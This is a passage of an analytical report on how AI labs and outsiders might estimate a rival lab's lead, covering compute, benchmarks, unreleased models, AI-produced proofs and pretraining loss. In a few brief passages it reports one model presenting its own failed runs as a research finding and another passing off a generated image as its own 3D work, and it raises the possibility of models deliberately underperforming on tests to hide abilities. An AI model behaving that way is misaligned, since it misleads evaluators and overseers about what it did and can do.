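A lab divides its compute between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If Anthropic was using 70% of its compute for research at the end of 2025 and OpenAI 50%, Anthropic would have had about 830,000 H100-equivalents for research and OpenAI about 870,000. OpenAI would then have had 46% more total compute than Anthropic but only 5% more for research.

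Research compute includes experiments as well as final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A lab can also move chips from serving customers to training without any visible change to its data centres. Meters on the chips might reveal this, but only if the labs agreed to install them.

Renting makes it harder to connect chips with a lab. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but at the end of June had about $321.4 billion in leases on capacity that was not yet available. Even a well-measured site may have an unknown user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents but marks Google DeepMind's use of it as speculative.

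The companies that rent out the chips know much more than this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic while competing with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that the three could "gain insight" into its compute needs. As suppliers, Google and SpaceX are therefore better placed than OpenAI to judge how much compute Anthropic has, although their contracts may restrict how they use the information.

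Some compute doesn't appear in the estimates. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centres covered about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30–79%. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Smuggled chips do count towards Nvidia's sales, but analysts assign them to the buyer on record instead of the lab that uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using compute without something like a requirement for sellers to identify their customers.

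### Effective compute

Labs also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Effective compute takes this into account:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here is measured against a fixed starting point. If a lab learns to train an equally good model with a third of the operations, its effective compute triples even with the same chips.

A widely used estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. That is close to the threefold gain in Anthropic's example of a typical year. OpenAI's physical compute has been growing fourfold a year. If the share it spends on training stays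 constant, its effective compute is growing about 11-fold a year, with a range of 7 to 21. The current rate could be higher, because the efficiency estimate predates the labs' heavy use of AI in their own research.

If the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halves every eight months, which is the central estimate, a lab whose algorithms are eight months ahead needs half as many chips as its rival. Outsiders can't see that advantage by looking at a data centre, and unless the lab publishes its methods or its training loss, they may not learn about it until the model comes out.

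### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests it did about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. This surprised many people, because US export rules barred DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's best chips.

DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. In its technical report on V3, the company put the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made to comply with the export rules. At $2 per chip-hour, this came to about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out its earlier research and experiments, but many commentators took it as the full cost of catching up with OpenAI, and on January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%.

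Other outsiders concluded that DeepSeek had far more chips than it had disclosed. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions that Nvidia could legally sell in China. Amodei cited that estimate and argued that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the normal yearly fall in costs. He had an interest in saying so, since he ran a competitor and wanted stricter export controls.

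The two numbers are compatible, because the V3 run would take 57 days on 2,048 chips and just over two days on 50,000. The chip-hours used in one run are therefore almost no evidence of how many chips a lab has.

In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s despite the export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000 and used 512 H800s. It also acknowledged owning some A100s, an older Nvidia chip, but did not say how many chips it had in total.

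In 2026 outsiders still depended on leaks for information about AI labs' hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure in unusual detail. According to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, DeepSeek is also widely reported to train on Huawei's chips, but the company hasn't confirmed this in its technical reports.

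Anyone who had judged DeepSeek by its known chips would have underestimated it. However, DeepSeek was repeating something OpenAI had already shown to be possible, which is easier than doing it first. DeepSeek's R1 model is good evidence that a lab with modest compute can stay within months of the leaders, but weaker evidence that such a lab could overtake them.

### Spending and revenue

Financial records can show a lab's plans years ahead. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, Forlini reports. By November it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September 30, about three times the annual rate of its compute spending in the second quarter.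 Rivals know these figures only because Anthropic was selling shares to the public, and a private lab could sign similar contracts without publishing them.

These commitments are weak evidence that Anthropic is close to AGI. It would need the chips if AGI were near, but also if it only expected businesses to keep buying its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and reads Anthropic as saying it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. That is useful evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do, though a company selling shares has reasons to describe its prospects ambitiously.

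Revenue mostly reflects what customers think of models already on sale. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing, and blamed it partly on users' dislike of several recent models. Within weeks, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier because of evidence that Anthropic's research was speeding up. A rival that relied on revenue would have wrongly moved its estimate later.

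### Ruling labs out and getting early warning

Suppose one lab had only Horinger and another had all of Colossus 2. The second lab would have almost 14 times as much compute, so the first would need algorithms almost 14 times as efficient to match it. That gap equals two and a half years of algorithmic progress at the central rate, and more than a year and a half even at the fastest rate in the range. Few labs could keep such a large algorithmic lead while researchers change jobs and publish papers. Unless the first lab had a lot of hidden compute, it would be very unlikely to reach AGI before the second, though it could follow a few months later by copying, as DeepSeek did.

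Anthropic could probably set aside most small developers on these grounds when judging whether its "in the lead" scenario applies. It could not rule out OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI, because each probably had more than half a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Outsiders can also use construction to estimate a site's future compute, often a year or more ahead, which is useful for a trigger with a two-year window. The builders of Colossus 2 began clearing land in February 2025, and the site had over a million H100-equivalents by June 2026. Epoch AI expects it to have 1.8 million in early 2027, based partly on a building whose roof was half finished in June. Plans do slip, however, and Microsoft paused work on part of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

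But outsiders would also need to know how much compute AGI requires to show that a lab is close, and nobody knows that. Erdil and Kokotajlo could therefore agree on all the facts about chips and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. A lab with Colossus 2 to itself could finish the training in five months if AGI requires 10²⁸ operations, but would need about 41 years if it requires 10³⁰.

In December 2026, all five frontier labs already have enormous amounts of compute, and they would probably be adding more whether AGI was two years away or ten. A likelihood ratio of 3 for a huge new data centre would therefore be too high, and 1.1 or 1.2 seems more reasonable. If a software-only singularity is possible, the decisive progress could also happen on chips a lab already has, with no new construction for outsiders to notice.

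## Benchmarks and models that have not been released

Anyone can test the models a rival lab sells, but it is hard to tell what the lab does with its chips. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To estimate a lab's lead in months, an analyst has to combine results from many benchmarks and then estimate how long the trailing lab would need to close the gap. Both steps add error, and the resulting estimate covers only the models that outsiders can use.

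### From scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI took the method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It fits a curve to the results on each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.

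Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best score had risen 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5, or 1.6 points a month, so a five-point lead equals about three months of progress. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a second way to convert points to months. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points and four months, or two points a month. At that rate, Fable 5.2's lead was two and a half months.

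The lead disappeared much faster than that. By November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models roughly tied on the index. OpenAI can't have done three months of work in eight days, so it almost certainly had a better model than GPT-6 Astra when Fable 5.2 came out. The five-point gap between the two products therefore didn't measure the gap between the labs.

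Scores also change after a model's release. GPT-6 Astra started at 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and had reached 169 by late October, presumably because more results had come in. Those three points represent up to two months of progress. Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166 over the same period, so the gap between the two models changed by only a point.

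Since November, Epoch AI has also calculated the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which was about three points behind. An analyst can therefore be nearly certain which model is better even when the lead is less than two months.

Who leads, and by how much, depends on the subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The average lag across all subjects was four months.

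### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR times experts on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

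In the original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It now doubles every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. The doubling time turns a ratio of horizons into a lead:

lead in months = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

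A lab with a 40-hour horizon is one doubling, or 3.6 months, ahead of a rival with a 20-hour horizon. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's index, on which five points corresponded to about one doubling at launch.

Estimates of time horizons are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this uncertainty to a shortage of long tasks and a test that the best models had nearly solved. METR (2026) had measured how long people take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

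An error in the human task times that affects all models equally mostly cancels out when comparing two labs, but not when estimating how close one lab is to AGI. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 4.3 months of progress. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

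If AGI requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon is 5.6 doublings away, which would take 20 months. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI would reach that horizon in about May 2028, within the Charter's two-year window. If four working weeks were enough, OpenAI would get there in about April 2027. Nobody knows which length is right, or whether any length would be enough.

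Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

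METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The title goes on to say that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a lab could have a model with a week-long time horizon and still be some way from Anthropic's threshold of replacing all its researchers.

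### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025.

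Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists much higher scores for November 2026. They rise unevenly with the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 166 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 49 projects, far too many to be luck, but this lead is difficult to convert into months of progress. The three points between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's index correspond to a small improvement in freelance work, while the next five correspond to a doubling. Time horizons don't help with the conversion, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

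Epoch AI built another test from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, there were 11 tasks, and each model got one attempt, no human help and about as much context as a new employee would get. The score is the share of Epoch AI's requirements that the work met, and 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

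In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, despite being roughly level with Fable 5.2 on the index. The 17-point gap is large, but the test has only 11 tasks, and a model that scored zero instead of 90% on two of them would lower its average by 16 points.

Even a score of 82% doesn't mean that a model could do 82% of the job. Hong and colleagues note that models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that staff would have rejected or revised every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

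*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on another broad test, made up of 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and biology. It also describes the model as bad at software engineering. A lab could cite whichever of the two tests favors its own model to show that it is ahead.

### Where the scores go wrong

Nearly solved benchmarks can't distinguish between the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. On Epoch AI's curve relating capability to score, going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67%. A few errors in the answer key could hide a difference that large.

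Leaked questions inflate scores, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Epoch AI checked for a similar problem in a test on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which has been discussed online for almost a decade. Its researchers Mantell and Stewart also had models play the sequel, which came out this year. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Mantell and Stewart conclude that the models weren't relying only on what they already knew. A lab can also train for a benchmark without seeing its questions. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than other developers, in which case those models are further behind than they look.

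Unequal elicitation is harder to spot. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through further training, prompting or tools. In an earlier round of the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and other models $50. The larger budget was reasonable because Fable 5 costs more per word and would otherwise have run out of money, but a critic could still attribute its win to the extra money. In November, Fable 5.2 ran below its highest effort setting, so its 41.3% may be too low. OpenAI scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 using software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

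A lab that runs its own tests can choose which results to publish. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% on a robotics simulation and GPT-6 Astra scores 29.8%, but Anthropic ran that test itself. The table also includes a cybersecurity benchmark on which the labs' scores came from different tasks, so those scores are almost useless for measuring a lead. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

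Automated grading can overstate a model's progress. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own malformed 3D model. A judge could discover the substitution only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a lab could use such a judge to see which model is ahead, but not by how much.

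Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. It could then work more carefully than it would for a customer, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Deliberate failure is worse for a lab judging a rival, because it makes a dangerous model look weak. To notice it, the lab would probably need to read the model's reasoning, which companies don't usually show to competitors.

### How far ahead internal models are

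Even a perfect benchmark would not cover a lab's unreleased models. There appears to be no systematic public record of how long labs wait between finishing a model and selling it, but individual cases give minimum figures. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13, so it had the model for at least 13 days before most people could test it.

Before that release, Google looked much further behind than it was. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index, nine points below GPT-6 Astra's first score, or four and a half to six months behind at the two conversion rates. A few weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below GPT-6 Astra's revised score. "Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models, and a better model was already on its way, so Google's research had not suddenly sped up between the two releases.

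Let L be one lab's lead in released models, and let g be the number of months by which each lab's best internal model is ahead of its best released one. Then:

true lead = L + own g − rival's g

Suppose a lab's released model is three months ahead of its rival's, and its internal model is two months ahead of its released one. If the rival's internal model is between one and six months ahead of the rival's released model, the lab's true position is anywhere from four months ahead to one month behind. The lab knows the gap between its own two models, so all the uncertainty comes from the rival's gap.

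Restricted models widen the gap further. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers for cybersecurity and biology. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, which passes many questions on those subjects to older, weaker models. A rival that tested Fable 5.2 on hacking could therefore be measuring Claude Opus 4.8. The difference may be small outside those subjects. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%.

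Labs' published figures on automated research show that they use AI heavily in-house, but not how much better their internal models are than the ones they sell. Cotra worries that a leading company could release products only slightly better than its competitors' while keeping a far stronger model secret, as happens in the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton report her proposal that each company publish its highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. This would make g much easier to estimate. However, a company could still make less effort to elicit its model's best performance, and scores on a nearly solved benchmark would reveal little even if the company were honest.

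### What a proof reveals about a hidden model

Labs sometimes publish results from their internal models. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, but OpenAI had still not released the 1,147-page written proof, according to Linford (2026), *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

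On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as the mathematics site *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month.

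Both results are much harder to fake than a benchmark score. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so they couldn't have leaked, and a proof checker's output doesn't depend on who ran the test. Each result also shows that, by the publication date, the lab had a system that could do at least this much, with whatever help it received.

The amount of help is the main uncertainty. The committee that examined the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. A rival would also want to know how much computing the lab used and how often it failed. If a model has a probability q of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

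1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 independent attempts. A lab could therefore publish an impressive proof from such a model, as long as a computer can identify the successful attempt. A five-page counterexample seems more likely to come from this kind of search than a proof of more than a thousand pages, in which every step must be correct. The longer proof is probably better evidence of sustained work, although a team of AI agents could have built it in pieces.

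In much of AI research, finding out whether an idea works may require an expensive training run, and a lab can't do thousands of those. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. A proof is therefore better evidence of a rival's strength in mathematics than of how soon it will automate its research.

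A model described as "internal" may also be close to release. On November 7, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that an outside group had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days later. If that was the model, the proof gave rivals a few days' warning of a product but no evidence about whether Anthropic was holding back other models.

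If a lab reports that an unreleased model has proved a theorem, a rival can give the same problem to the lab's best public model, with the same hints and a similar budget. If the public model solves it, the result is no evidence that the lab has anything better. The rival needs to run this test quickly, because later models may have been trained on the proof.

### Silence, delays and unexplained results

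A rival should first compare a gap between releases with the lab's usual gaps. OpenAI released major models in March, April, September and November 2026, so two months without one are very weak evidence. Even a long gap may only mean a training run failed or the lab is short of chips. Suppose a lab close to AGI had a 40% chance of releasing nothing for six months, and any other lab had a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, so a six-month gap would raise a 20% estimate that the lab is close to AGI only to 25%.

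The significance of a delay depends on which stage the lab has postponed. If it delays a release, the model already exists, and the lab can use it while customers wait. The same is true when a lab withdraws a product, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable 5. By contrast, Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November to January will delay the next model for Anthropic too, so a few months without a release from Anthropic in 2027 would be no reason to suspect a hidden model.

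An unexplained result is the best evidence of the three, provided that public models can't reproduce it. It would matter more for Anthropic's promise than for OpenAI's, because one such result from OpenAI could cast doubt on a clear Anthropic lead, while a proof from Anthropic would be much weaker evidence that AGI is likely within two years.

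## Training loss as a common measure

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. A lab can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before training the model to follow instructions or building a product around it. Labs normally keep these figures secret because outsiders could use them to judge how good a lab's data and algorithms are, which they can't work out from its chips.

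On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, including one it had not released, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that labs use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. In his view, most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. Benchmarks also go out of date as models solve them, whereas OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

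Training loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, and the algorithms now matter a great deal. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Colossus 2 could perform more than 60 times that many operations in 100 days.

### How log-perplexity works

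A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, L, is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. Plain perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

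Suppose a line of code reads "return total;" and the model predicts its three tokens like this:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| ; | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 2.303, so the log-perplexity is 2.303 / 3 = 0.768 and the perplexity is e^0.768 = 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

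The conversion between loss and perplexity depends on the base of the logarithm. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains OpenAI's chart using the natural logarithm, which is standard in machine learning. With base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69. OpenAI measured all the models below on the same private sample of its own code. The internal model's value comes from 机器之心, and the other values come from *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026).

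| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Major results on open mathematics problems |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | Nothing specific |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative capabilities |

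Perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14 between the first ChatGPT and models that solve famous open problems. That drop looks small, probably because most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy even for a weaker model to guess. The gains come from the few tokens that depend on understanding what the code does.

### The range from 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" in this range because earlier falls in loss brought new abilities. Cornelißen reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks a similar run of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He doesn't know which abilities models in this range will have, and he suspects that nobody may be testing for them yet.

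OpenAI could soon reach a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. The internal model has 0.032 to go to reach 0.70 and 0.052 to reach 0.68. At the new rate, OpenAI would pass through this range in two and a half to four months, between February and March 2027. At the old rate, it would get there between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029.

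The faster rate rests on less than a year of data. Loss also has a minimum, because some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, and nobody knows how low that minimum is. Close to it, a tiny improvement in loss could reflect a very large improvement in understanding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for decades, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), posted on Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the objection. The objection is serious because Pachocki matched values to abilities after seeing both. Pachocki would presumably reply that a lab can know something new is coming without knowing what it is, and that this is enough for a warning. But it isn't enough for the Charter's trigger, because if a rival announced a loss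 of 0.69 on OpenAI's own test, OpenAI would have good reason to expect new abilities from that rival but no way to turn 0.69 into a probability of AGI within two years.

### Progress that loss leaves out

After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This can make a model far more capable without changing the loss of the base model underneath. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, makes this a main objection. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

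| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

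Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A rival that watched only this number would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning does not lower perplexity, and he wants limits based on other measurements as well.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, estimated how much progress loss leaves out. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. Loss therefore missed about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% range of 35–75%). Two models with the same loss released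 a year apart would differ by about six months of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models, where labs may spend much more on reinforcement learning.

Loss can also improve faster than ability. According to 机器之心, METR found that Epoch AI's index had not sped up nearly as much in 2026 as OpenAI's loss. METR has since suggested that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, offers evidence that the model with the lowest perplexity isn't always the most accurate.

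### Is the sharp fall in 2026 real?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. For example, OpenAI tests its models on code, and it may have trained recent models on more code. They would then predict code better without having improved as much at anything else.

Ivanov's data are some evidence against this explanation. He measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice of material made little difference to his main result. But he studied other companies' models, and OpenAI could have changed its training more than those companies did. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

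Another possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer makes fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so GPT-4o's loss would look too high. That could explain part of the flat stretch before 2026, but not the fall afterwards unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

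Anthropic's figures are the best check available, because they come from a different company and a different body of code. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning steeply down in 2026, but the values it lists suggest a milder change than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year, which is two and a half times as fast. OpenAI's rate rose sevenfold. Some of Anthropic's drop between February 2025 and April 2026 may also have happened in 2026, which would make the turn sharper. Anthropic's data therefore support a real acceleration, but not one as large as OpenAI's. Because Anthropic also tests on code, its data can't settle Ord's point about training data.

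Even if loss really did start falling seven times as fast, that would not mean ability was growing seven times as fast. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that equal steps on the usual scales of general ability don't represent equal gains. A step from 0.80 to 0.76 could be a far larger or smaller gain than one from 0.99 to 0.95.

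### What a fair comparison would need

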